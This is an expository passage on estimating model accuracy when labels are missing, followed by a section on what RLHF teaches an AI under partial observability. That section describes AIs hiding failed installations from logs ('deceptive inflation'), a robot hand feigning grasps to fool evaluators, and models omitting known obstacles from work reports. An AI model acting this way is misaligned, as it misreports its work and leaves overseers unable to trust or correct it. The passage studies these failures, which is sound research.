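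Suppose an automatic grader reads whatever reports exist and judges whether the model was right about each case. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model was really right about case i and 0 if not, and let ŷᵢ be the grader's verdict. With n cases, of which n_L have labels, one common version of the formula is

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n_L) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ),

where the first sum covers all cases and the second only the labelled ones. If the grader marks the model right in 510 of the 600 labelled cases and 320 of the other 400, its average verdict is 83%. On the labelled cases it was 5 percentage points too harsh (85% against 90%), so the corrected estimate is 88%.

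The grader doesn't need to be accurate, because the second sum removes its average error, but a bad grader can make the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, which is chosen from the data and shrinks towards 0 when the predictions are useless.

The grader also must not be trained on the labels used for the correction. Song and colleagues tested this on American housing data, using predictions to help estimate how prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length. When they trained the prediction model partly on the labels they then used for the correction, in the worst case the 90% intervals for three of the four quantities contained the true value only about half the time. The model's errors on those homes were smaller than its errors elsewhere because it had been trained on their labels.

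### If recorded features explain the gaps

Labels are rarely a fair sample of all cases, but they may be a fair sample of cases that share certain recorded features. Suppose half of the 1,000 village-months are near towns and half are remote:

| | Cases | Labelled | Model right | Accuracy on labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near towns | 500 | 450 | 420 | 93% |
| Remote | 500 | 150 | 120 | 80% |

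Remote cases make up half of the test set but only a quarter of the labels. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each labelled case 1/r(x) times, where r(x) is the share of cases with features x that have a label:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ yᵢ ÷ r(xᵢ), summed over the labelled cases.

Here that gives (420 ÷ 0.9 + 120 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 1,000, or 87%. The same weighting would correct the recall estimate in the biopsy example if the doctors had chosen the 83 unflagged patients at random. Each of the 2 cases they found would count as 10, so the test's estimated recall would be 80 out of 100.

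*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives two conditions for this weighting. First, among cases with the same features, whether a label exists must not depend on the outcome, which nobody can test with the data. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label (positivity). The paper extends the method to a model tested in one population and intended for another, by also multiplying each case's weight by how much more or less common its features are in the new population. In experiments with intensive-care records, correcting for both missing labels and the change in population came closer to the model's true error than correcting for only one.

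Analysts can also combine weighting with a model m(x) of how often the evaluated system is right:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ m(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ÷ r(xᵢ),

with the first sum over all cases and the second over the labelled ones. This is called a doubly robust estimate, because it settles on the right answer in large samples if either m or r is correct. Song and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is the special case in which r is the same for everyone.

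#### When missing labels look like zeros

These formulas require analysts to know which labels are missing. Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't, because it treats every zero as unknown. In the simplest version, every attack has the same reporting probability r, so

chance of a recorded attack = r × chance of an attack.

An analyst can train a model to predict recorded attacks and then divide its output by r, the share of attacks that are recorded. If the model gives a district a 6% chance of a recorded attack and r is 30%, the chance of any attack, recorded or not, is 20%.

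Without outside information, analysts can estimate r only by making a further assumption, commonly that some cases are certain to be positive. If the most dangerous districts had an attack every month, the share of their months with a recorded attack would equal r. But suppose attacks happen there in 60% of months, and half of those months have a recorded attack. The dataset then shows attacks in 30% of months, so the analyst takes r to be 30% instead of 50% and overestimates the number of attacks everywhere by two-thirds.

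Scoring can allow r to vary between places. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty for a forecast if an attack happened and ℓ₀ the penalty if none did. Then

total penalty = Σ [ℓ₁ ÷ r + (1 − 1/r) × ℓ₀] + Σ ℓ₀,

where the first sum covers recorded attacks and the second covers zeros. If r is 30%, each recorded attack stands for 3.33 attacks. The other 2.33 are hidden among the zeros, so the formula takes 2.33 zeros back out. On average this gives the penalty that complete labels would have given, provided that the dataset contains no false reports and that r depends only on recorded features. Weighting recorded attacks by 1/r also gives model X in the earlier two-region example its true recall of 50%.

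#### Filling in the missing labels

Multiple imputation replaces each missing label with a random draw, calculates the score, and repeats this many times to get a range. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, adapted it to evaluating classifiers. For each unlabelled case they estimate pᵢ, the chance that the label would be positive. The chance that the model was right, qᵢ, is then pᵢ if the model predicted a positive and 1 − pᵢ if it didn't, so the average accuracy over many draws is

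(number right among labelled cases + Σ qᵢ) ÷ n,

with the sum over unlabelled cases. They prove that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all follow approximately a bell curve across the draws, so an analyst can calculate the range without simulating it.

In the village example, 50 of the unlabelled cases are near towns and 350 are remote. Using 93% and 80% for the chance that the model was right gives an accuracy of 87%, the same as weighting, and about 95% of draws fall between 85% and 88%. That range is narrow because it reflects only random variation between draws, not the possibility that the 93% and 80% are wrong for unlabelled cases.

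Dervovic and Cashmore tested the method on six public datasets. When they hid 30% of the labels at random, its estimates of recall were off by about 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 from ignoring the hidden cases. The method needed good probabilities, and the error rose to about 10 points when they set every pᵢ to one half.

### When the outcome affects whether a label exists

Suppose the model was right about only 240 of the 400 unlabelled village-months, perhaps because gunmen cut phone lines before the raids that are hardest to predict. Its true accuracy is then (540 + 240) ÷ 1,000, or 78%. Every estimate so far is at least 8 points too high, and the range from multiple imputation excludes the true figure. Prediction-powered inference even corrects in the wrong direction, because it estimates the grader's error from labelled cases alone. The grader was 5 points too harsh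 on those cases but 20 points too generous on the unlabelled ones.

Song and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their housing data, where they knew every price and could choose which ones to hide. They made homes above a price cutoff two, five or ten times as likely to keep their labels. All six methods they compared gave biased estimates, including the classical one that used only labelled homes. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger, and any estimates close to the truth were so by accident. The correction failed because errors on labelled homes did not represent errors on unlabelled ones. The same problem applies to estimating a classifier's accuracy, although Song and colleagues were estimating the relationship between prices and other features.

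This result seems to conflict with Dervovic and Cashmore's claim that their method's results are generally correct even when labels are missing not at random. They also prove that the method tolerates errors in the probabilities pᵢ, but the proof requires those errors to average to zero among the cases with missing labels. A simple calculation shows that this assumption can fail badly.

Suppose that attacks occur in 20% of a district's months, and that investigators obtain a label for 80% of peaceful months but only 30% of months with an attack. Of every 100 months, they label 64 peaceful ones and 6 with attacks, so 9% of the labelled months have attacks. Of the 30 unlabelled months, 14 have attacks, or 47%. An imputation model that learned from the labelled months would give the unlabelled ones a 9% chance of an attack. The proof covers random noise around the 47%, but not a systematic error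 of this size.

When Dervovic and Cashmore chose which labels to hide based partly on the labels' values, every method did worse than when they hid labels at random, and ignoring the hidden cases gave better estimates of recall than imputation did. Imputation also had an advantage in these experiments, because the model that supplied the probabilities had learned from fully labelled training data. Conflict analysts have no such data, so the paper's claim of robustness shouldn't reassure them.

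### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

Schubert and colleagues found a real case in which selective labels appear to have reversed a model's ranking. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a hospital's emergency department. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass operation within ten days, which required doctors to first examine the coronary arteries with a catheter. The data included 2,437 visits that led to a catheter examination and 65,854 in which patients had neither this examination nor a stress test.

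Schubert and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the tested patients. For the untested patients, the researchers checked whether the models predicted serious heart problems or death within 30 days. Those scores were 0.381 to 0.478, which means the patients whom the models rated as safer tended to do worse.

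They explain that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns this association, which doesn't hold among untested patients.

The comparison is imperfect because the outcome changed along with the patients. Not every missed heart attack leads to a serious event within 30 days, and some of these events have other causes. But models trained on Chinese data to detect types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which may not show up on an ECG, scored 0.310. The choice of outcome alone can't account for this difference, which makes the explanation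 much more convincing.

Schubert and colleagues also simulated the problem and tried to fix it with weights. Weighting by the true chance of being tested, which depended partly on information that the doctors had and the model didn't, prevented the reversal, but weighting only by the features the model could see did not. So modeling selection carefully isn't enough if the data omit what the people making the selection knew.

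### Bounds on the score

If analysts can't defend an assumption about the missing labels, they can calculate the best and worst scores consistent with the data. For example, a model might be right about 540 of 600 labeled cases, with another 400 cases unlabeled. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is 54% if it was wrong about every unlabeled case and 94% if it was right about every one. These bounds hold however the labels went missing, as long as the 600 labels are correct. The gap between the bounds equals the share of labels that are missing, so collecting more data with the same share missing won't narrow it.

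Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, take a middle approach, weighting by the causes of selection they can observe in the whole population and assuming the worst about the rest. In a simplified version, suppose the model was correct on 70% of labelled remote cases without phone coverage, and nobody knows how many of the unlabelled remote cases lack coverage. At worst, all 350 lack it, and the model was correct on 245 of them. Adding 47 of the 50 unlabelled cases near towns gives an overall accuracy of at least 83%.

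This is more cautious than weighting alone, but still above the true 78%. The bound assumes that, among cases with the same location and phone coverage, the outcome doesn't affect which ones get labels. Liu, Wang and Altman found that their bound was tight and robust in tests on medical data, including a case of real selection bias. That is useful for hospitals, where income or education may explain much of who appears in the data, but it wouldn't protect an analyst from the bias created when gunmen silence witnesses.

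Dervovic and Cashmore dismiss assumption-free bounds as too loose to be useful, even when only 10% to 30% of labels are missing. The bounds are often too loose to judge a single model, but they can be much tighter for comparing two, because the missing labels affect the comparison only where the models disagree. Suppose the first model was right about 540 of the 600 labelled cases and a second was right about 470, and they gave different answers in 50 of the 400 unlabelled cases. The first model leads by 70 labelled cases, and the unlabelled cases can change that lead by at most 50. Over all 1,000 cases, it is therefore better by between 2 and 12 percentage points, whatever the missing labels are.

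Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a related result about fairness. They count an algorithm as fairer if it gives favourable decisions to two groups at more similar rates. Sometimes the data show that an existing algorithm can't be on the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing labels are. In that case they can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing labels. A regulator could then reject the existing algorithm without estimating its accuracy.

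### What a small random audit adds

The most reliable way to narrow the bounds is to label a random sample of the unlabelled cases. Suppose investigators choose 40 of the 400 unlabelled village-months at random, establish what happened in all 40, and find that the model was right about 24, or 60%. This implies that it was right about roughly 240 of the 400, which makes its overall accuracy about 78%.

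The standard error of the 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points. Adjusting for the fact that the audit covered a tenth of the unlabelled cases lowers it to 7.3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 14 points, but it applies to only 40% of the test set, so the margin for overall accuracy is about 6 points. The 40 extra labels narrow the range for overall accuracy from 54%–94% to roughly 72%–84%.

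The audit works even if the original labels were missing not at random, because the investigators chose the 400 cases at random. They could, for example, give remote villages a higher probability of selection than villages near towns, then weight each result by the inverse of that probability. The weights are then known, and the untestable assumption behind inverse-probability weighting becomes true by design.

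Prediction-powered inference is also valid on an audit sample. If the grader's verdicts had a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, using them optimally would shrink the margin of error by a fifth, from about 6 points to 5. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the truth exceeds 1 ÷ √(number of labels − 2). For 40 labels, that threshold is about 0.16, which a reasonable grader should exceed.

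All of this depends on the investigators finding an answer for every case they draw. If they can't establish the truth for 10 of the 40, and the model was right about 18 of the other 30, its accuracy on the unlabelled cases could be anything from 18/40 to 28/40. Its overall accuracy is then between 72% and 82%, or between about 66% and 87% after allowing for sampling error. Replacing the 10 difficult cases with easier ones would narrow the range but bring back the selection that the audit was meant to remove.

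### Expert judgement when no audit is possible

Some labels can never be observed. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether continued treatment would have worked. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had an unknowable outcome for this or a similar reason. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

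Shen and colleagues scored models separately on the two groups. For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes they used AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the others they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average. They compared a neural network trained only on known outcomes with versions that gave more weight to known poor outcomes and also learned to match the experts:

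| | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate matching | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong matching | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The models have similar AUROCs, but for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and mostly give the patients a much better chance of recovery. The model learned from a group in which 68% recovered, partly because doctors had withdrawn treatment from many of the patients they thought least likely to recover.

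The other two models fit the experts but are much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Giving each of these patients a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of about 0.22, slightly better than the moderately matched model's score and far better than the strongly matched model's. Both models still rank patients well, but their probabilities are much too low for the patients who did recover. Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off for hospitals to weigh. The size of the loss in accuracy also suggests that these models lack the information, or the right training, to separate the two groups of patients.

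A prediction can match the experts' estimates and still be wrong. Shen and colleagues call these estimates imperfect reference signals, not ground truth. Doctors never see what would have happened to the patients from whom they withdrew treatment, so a doctor could be too pessimistic for a whole career and never be corrected. UCDP's coders have the same problem with death tolls. Expert estimates are most useful for exposing disagreements that couldn't be seen in the known outcomes, such as the 41-point gap.

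### Using these methods on conflict data

Apart from learning with positive and unlabelled cases, these methods were not built for a table in which missing labels look like zeros. An analyst would have to supply something that conflict datasets lack:

| Method | What the analyst must supply | Where almost no attacks are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, positive-unlabelled learning | The reporting probability for each kind of place | A few records get enormous weights |
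| Multiple imputation | The chance that each zero hides an attack | Those chances have to come from other places |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of checked zeros | Fails unless the sample includes such places |
| Bounds | A limit on false reports | Valid but very wide |
| Random audit | Access to the sampled places | Works if investigators can establish the truth |

Weighting is the easiest method to try, because overlapping news sources can be used to estimate the probability that an attack is reported. If two independent agencies report 60% and 40% of attacks, together they report 76%, so each recorded attack is given a weight of 1/0.76, or about 1.32. This calculation requires the sources to be independent. Even a correct regional average doesn't show where the missing attacks were, as in the Bogotá crime simulation.

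Weighting each recorded attack by the inverse of its reporting probability becomes unreliable as that probability approaches zero. If a region has 500 attacks and 1% are recorded, the dataset will contain about five, each with a weight of 100. Even by chance alone, a count of five is compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,170 attacks. If the analyst also mistakes the 1% reporting probability for 2%, the estimate halves. If no attack is ever recorded, there is nothing to weight, and a model's recall in that region could be anything from 0% to 100%.

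Bounds on recall are wide even where reporting is better. The earlier model's 60 warnings matched 40 of the 50 recorded attacks in 1,000 district-months. If any of the 950 zeros could be an unrecorded attack, its recall is between 4% and 86%. An outside estimate of the total number of attacks can narrow this range considerably. If an estimate from overlapping lists put the number of missing attacks at 30 or fewer, recall would be at least 50%, because the model would have flagged at least 40 of at most 80 attacks. Using the total to bound recall avoids guessing which zeros are wrong, and seems better than dividing the total among districts.

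An audit would be better still, but when events are rare it has to check many cases. Suppose investigators check all 20 unmatched warnings and find no attacks, then check 40 of the 930 quiet district-months at random and again find none. As a rule of thumb, finding nothing in n random cases means the true rate is probably below 3/n. Here that limit is 7.5%, so the quiet district-months could still hide 70 attacks, and recall could be as low as 33%. Checking 300 quiet district-months and finding nothing would raise the minimum recall to about 67%. Forty cases were enough to measure accuracy in the village example because the model's errors there were common.

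At the prices Racek and colleagues quote for recent high-resolution satellite images, one image of a whole 55-kilometre cell would cost roughly $75,000 to $150,000, so auditing even 40 cells would cost millions of dollars. Investigators could instead sample individual villages, or use free radar and fire data to screen the cells first. They would still miss killings that left no visible damage, and would have to keep those village-months in the audit as unknown.

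## What does an AI learn from supervisors who see only part of what it does?

Developers use people's judgements to train AI systems as well as to test them, so gaps in what those people see can change how a system behaves and also distort its test score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which attempts people will prefer. They then train the AI to act in ways the reward model scores highly. Companies have used RLHF or variants of it for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots.

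The person rating an AI's output often sees little of what the AI did. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not read the web pages it drew on, and a programmer may check only the last lines of a log thousands of lines long. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an AI under this kind of partial observability.

### True and believed returns

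In their model, every state that the AI brings about has a reward, which measures how much the supervisor values it. The true return, G, of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. A supervisor who sees everything prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

σ(β × (G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

and β measures how consistently the supervisor picks the better attempt. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. If β is 1 and the first attempt is better by 2, it is 88%. With enough choices, developers can work backwards from these percentages to the differences in return, which is all they need to find the best behaviour.

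A supervisor who sees only a log has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues describe this guess as a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log. The believed return, G_obs, is the average of the true returns of those possibilities, weighted by probability. Standard RLHF treats the supervisor's choices as if the supervisor had seen everything that happened, so it learns the believed return instead of the true one.

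For a given attempt, the two can differ in either direction:

- **Overestimation error** is G_obs − G if the attempt looks better than it was, and 0 otherwise.
- **Underestimation error** is G − G_obs if the attempt looks worse than it was, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is an AI's way of choosing actions. Averaging over all the attempts that a policy produces gives its average true return, believed return and errors. Lang and colleagues then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

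- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher believed return than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return than the reference.

Deceptive inflation means the AI makes its work look better than it is, while overjustification means it gives up too much to give the supervisor a more accurate picture. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but goes through every detail until the time runs out.

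### Why one of the failures must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF learns a policy that does not have the highest true return, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations and that developers have unlimited comparisons, so that training finds a policy with the highest believed return. They also assume that the truly best policy does not have the highest believed return.

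The proof follows from the definitions. For any attempt, the believed return equals the true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the learned one therefore gives

change in believed return = change in true return + change in overestimation − change in underestimation.

The believed return goes up while the true return goes down, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. Increased overestimation with a higher believed return is called deceptive inflation, and reduced underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

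The argument holds whatever the supervisor believes about unseen events. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the AI on people's choices without a separate reward model. But it doesn't show how often RLHF settles on the wrong policy or how much value is lost when it does. Real people also don't choose according to a neat formula. Lang and colleagues call their formula optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

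A supervisor can overrate an AI that is doing the best thing available and underrate one that isn't. In another of the paper's examples, the best action looks identical to a disastrous one, so training steers the AI to a mediocre action that the supervisor can't confuse with the disaster, even though the supervisor underrates the mediocre action too. Measuring how far a supervisor misjudges a system therefore doesn't measure how well the system was trained.

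### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI that sets up software on a user's computer. It installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. The supervisor sees only the log. By adding a few characters to the installation command, the AI can discard any error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace. The supervisor values the four outcomes as follows, with an extra penalty of 1 for a hidden failure:

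| After installing the drivers | Log entry about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops | None | 1 |
| CUDA installation succeeds | Success | 11 |
| CUDA installation fails, normal logging | Error | −4 |
| CUDA installation fails, errors hidden | None | −5 |

A log without a CUDA entry could mean that the AI stopped, which has a return of 1, or that it hid a failure, which has a return of −5. The supervisor's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. At 50% suspicion, the log has a believed return of −2. This is better than the −4 for showing the error message, so RLHF rewards the AI for hiding the error.

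In general, if the penalty is r and the suspicion is s, the silent log has a believed return of 1 − s × (5 + r). This exceeds −4 whenever

s < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

With a penalty of 1, the AI benefits from hiding errors unless the supervisor's suspicion of a hidden failure is above 83%. The threshold falls to 50% with a penalty of 5 and to 20% with a penalty of 20. The supervisor's dislike of hidden failures affects training only in proportion to that suspicion.

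The averages for each policy depend on how likely the installation is to succeed. Bold marks the best policy in each case:

| Chance of success | Policy | True return | Believed return, 50% suspicion | Believed return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Install, errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
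| 10% | Stop after the drivers | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Install, errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, a suspicious supervisor teaches the AI the right behaviour, while a moderately trusting one teaches it deceptive inflation. When the chance is only 10%, the AI should stop after installing the drivers, but neither supervisor teaches it to. With the moderately trusting supervisor (50% suspicion), it learns to try anyway and hide the likely failure. With the suspicious one (90%), it learns to make the attempt with normal logging, because stopping would look like a cover-up. This overjustification lowers the true reward by 3.5.

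Making supervisors more or less suspicious would not help. Stopping always produces the silent log, while trying and hiding any errors produces the same log if the attempt fails and a visible success if it works. Trying this way therefore always looks better than stopping, as long as success is possible.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting reward models to a simulated supervisor's choices. They kept the chance of success at 50% and varied the penalty and the supervisor's suspicion. The AI switched between hiding errors and normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. The runs confirm the mathematics for a tiny, fully specified problem, but they involved no real people, so they are not evidence of how suspicious real supervisors are.

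### Reading silence as success

A supervisor can also mistake a lack of errors for success. In a second example, the AI installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the AI installed NumPy successfully or never tried. The AI can turn on verbose logging, which proves success but fills the log with text that the supervisor doesn't want.

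If stopping after Python is worth 0, then by Lang and colleagues' figures a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. When success has a 50% chance, the best policy is to try quietly, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for trying with verbose logging.

If the supervisor is 90% sure that silence means success, the silent log has a believed return of 4.5. The AI can get that log every time by skipping NumPy, so it learns to stop after Python. If the supervisor is only 10% sure, the believed return is 0.5, and the AI learns to use verbose logging. The learned behavior changes at 30%. The AI never learns to try NumPy without verbose logging, because that risks a visible error and at best produces the same log as skipping it.

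An analyst who enters a zero for every empty district-month assumes that no reports means peace. This trusting supervisor makes the same inference, which amounts to a suspicion of 0%. In the CUDA example, an AI with such a supervisor would learn to hide errors however large the penalty.

Conflict data and RLHF differ in what causes information to go missing. Gunmen who cut a phone line may want to keep a raid out of the news, but they gain nothing from a forecaster's score. In RLHF, the AI's own actions determine what enters the log, and training favours actions that leave a log the supervisor likes. The labels are missing not at random, and training strengthens the pattern.

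A supervisor's belief can also become outdated as the AI learns. Suppose that at first, half of all logs without a CUDA entry come from hidden failures, so a suspicion of 50% is accurate. Once the AI has learned to hide every error and never to stop early, all such logs come from hidden failures, and the accurate suspicion is 100%. A supervisor who noticed the change would start to reward normal logging again. Lang and colleagues show that the whole problem would disappear, even with no observations, if the supervisor knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic, since a supervisor who knew how the AI behaves would have little need for the log.

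### When developers know what the supervisor believes

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes the supervisor saw everything. Lang and colleagues also asked what developers could recover if they knew and accounted for the supervisor's beliefs.

The NumPy example then has a full solution. Each step earns the same reward wherever it occurs, so developers can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs in which those steps appear. That value is 0. They also know that the supervisor gives the silent log a believed return of 4.5 and is 90% sure that it means success. If x is the value of a quiet success, then

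0.9 × x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and therefore x = 5,

which is correct. The supervisor who is only 10% sure gives the silent log a believed return of 0.5, and 0.1 × x = 0.5 also gives 5. With the right values, training picks the quiet installation in both cases.

This resembles dividing the number of recorded attacks by the reporting probability. But while that correction requires the true probability, correcting the feedback requires developers to know only what the supervisor believes silence means, even if that belief is very inaccurate. Assuming that developers know this belief is a new kind of identifying assumption, because it concerns the supervisor's mind instead of the events.

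In the CUDA example, even perfect knowledge of the supervisor's beliefs isn't enough to determine what the supervisor values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI chose to discard error messages. If the supervisor considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value, which is 11. Both cases could be worth 11, but a success with normal logging could also be worth 1 and a success with errors hidden 21. An AI trained on the second pair of values would hide errors.

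Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the rewards that would leave the believed return of every possible log unchanged, apart from adding the same constant to them all. They prove that feedback determines the true return, up to such a constant, only if no ambiguity remains. More comparisons can't remove the ambiguity, just as a larger conflict dataset can't separate the number of attacks from the probability that an attack is reported.

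Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with the version that accounts for beliefs in four settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF chose a worse policy in all four. The other version chose the best policy in three and still hid errors in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. Therefore, only the two successes in the NumPy example can be credited to the method.

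If no ambiguity remains, small errors about the supervisor's beliefs cause only small errors in estimating the true return. How small the errors about beliefs must be depends on the case. Developers who thought the 90% supervisor was 80% sure would estimate the value of a quiet success at 5.6 instead of 5. Developers who thought the 10% supervisor was 5% sure would estimate it at 10, twice the true value. The correction is therefore least reliable when the supervisor gives little probability to the possibility that matters.

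Any of this would be hard to apply outside a toy problem, because nobody reviewing an AI's work assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer, and different supervisors believe different things. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about, such as whether the program runs. They also warn that when the feedback remains ambiguous, some of the values that fit it would lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

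### Verdicts on cases that look alike

Lang and colleagues' results depend on assumptions about how their supervisor forms beliefs and makes choices. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states a limit that needs neither assumption. If a judge's verdict depends only on what the judge perceives, the judge will give the same verdict on any two cases that look the same to them.

Mahran's result follows almost immediately from its premise, but it rules out some tempting remedies. Suppose two installations leave identical logs, but one of them hid a failure. No judge who sees only the logs can tell the two apart, however clever or strict, and neither can an AI model that reads them a thousand times. A judge who tossed a coin could give them different verdicts, but not because of the failure. Showing the judge the discarded error message would work, because the two cases would then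 look different. The result doesn't show how often such cases occur, which depends on the task and on what the judge sees.

The supervisor can't get around the limit by choosing strategically either. In another example from Lang and colleagues, two of three possible outcomes look the same. Suppose those two are worth 1 and 10, and the third is worth 0. The action meant to produce the 10 produces the 0 instead one time in ten, so it is worth 9 on average. The other two actions always produce the intended outcome.

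Whatever the supervisor chooses, training has to give the lookalike outcomes the same score. If that score is higher than the visible outcome's, the AI picks the action worth 1, because that action always leads to a lookalike. If it is lower, the AI picks the action worth 0. The AI never learns to pick the action worth 9 because the supervisor can't tell the lookalikes apart, and no voting method can fix that.

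### Omissions by trained models

In an early case from 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned instead to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. From that angle, the evaluators could not tell this from a real grasp, and they rewarded both.

People can also miss things in full view if they don't have time to check them, so an evaluator with a few minutes for a long answer has, in effect, seen only part of it. Lang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others of language models trained on the judgements of evaluators with limited time, and they count the misleading behaviour that emerged as evidence of deceptive inflation. In its safety report on the o1 model the same year, OpenAI wrote that the model sometimes left out important information.

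Those models are now several generations old, but omissions remain a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's summary of its safety tests, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company regards such omissions as a form of deception.

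A report that leaves out an obstacle resembles the log that leaves out a failed installation. If the people or programs that graded the models during training were given mainly the final reports, they may have scored the ones without bad news higher, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts. But this evidence doesn't show that the graders' limited view caused the omissions. Graders may have rewarded short reports, for example, and the models may have cut obstacles along with other details. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with graders who see everything it does and one with graders who see only its reports.

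Mowshowitz is pessimistic about the similar scores on the other alignment tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to become harder, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor has fallen behind. The omissions are less likely to be misleading, because a model trying to look good in a test would be unlikely to leave out an obstacle the testers already knew about, unless it failed to recognise the test or misjudged what the testers could see.

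Omissions are harder to count in ordinary use than in a test, because counting them requires knowing what the obstacles were. A user who sees only the report can't tell whether the model met no obstacles or met some and left them out.

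## Where have the supervisors of deployed AI lacked sight?

Supervisors of AI systems already in use have missed harm because nobody looked, because their tools could not detect it, or because a company did not give outsiders the evidence. All three happened with Facebook in Myanmar.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook used software to rank posts and look for ones that broke its rules, and paid people to review posts that the software or users had flagged. According to a Reuters investigation from August 2018, only two of those reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015. Before that, most of the people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and a reviewer who can't read the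 posts is an extreme example of this.

The software didn't make up for the shortage of reviewers. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese letters differently from the international Unicode standard, so the same word could be stored as two different strings of characters. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. Facebook therefore relied heavily on users to report hate speech, but people who agreed with a hateful post had little reason to report it.

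Activists and researchers had warned Facebook for years about hate speech in Myanmar. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission on the army's campaign against the Rohingya called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech there, which outsiders needed to judge that response. Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online that August.

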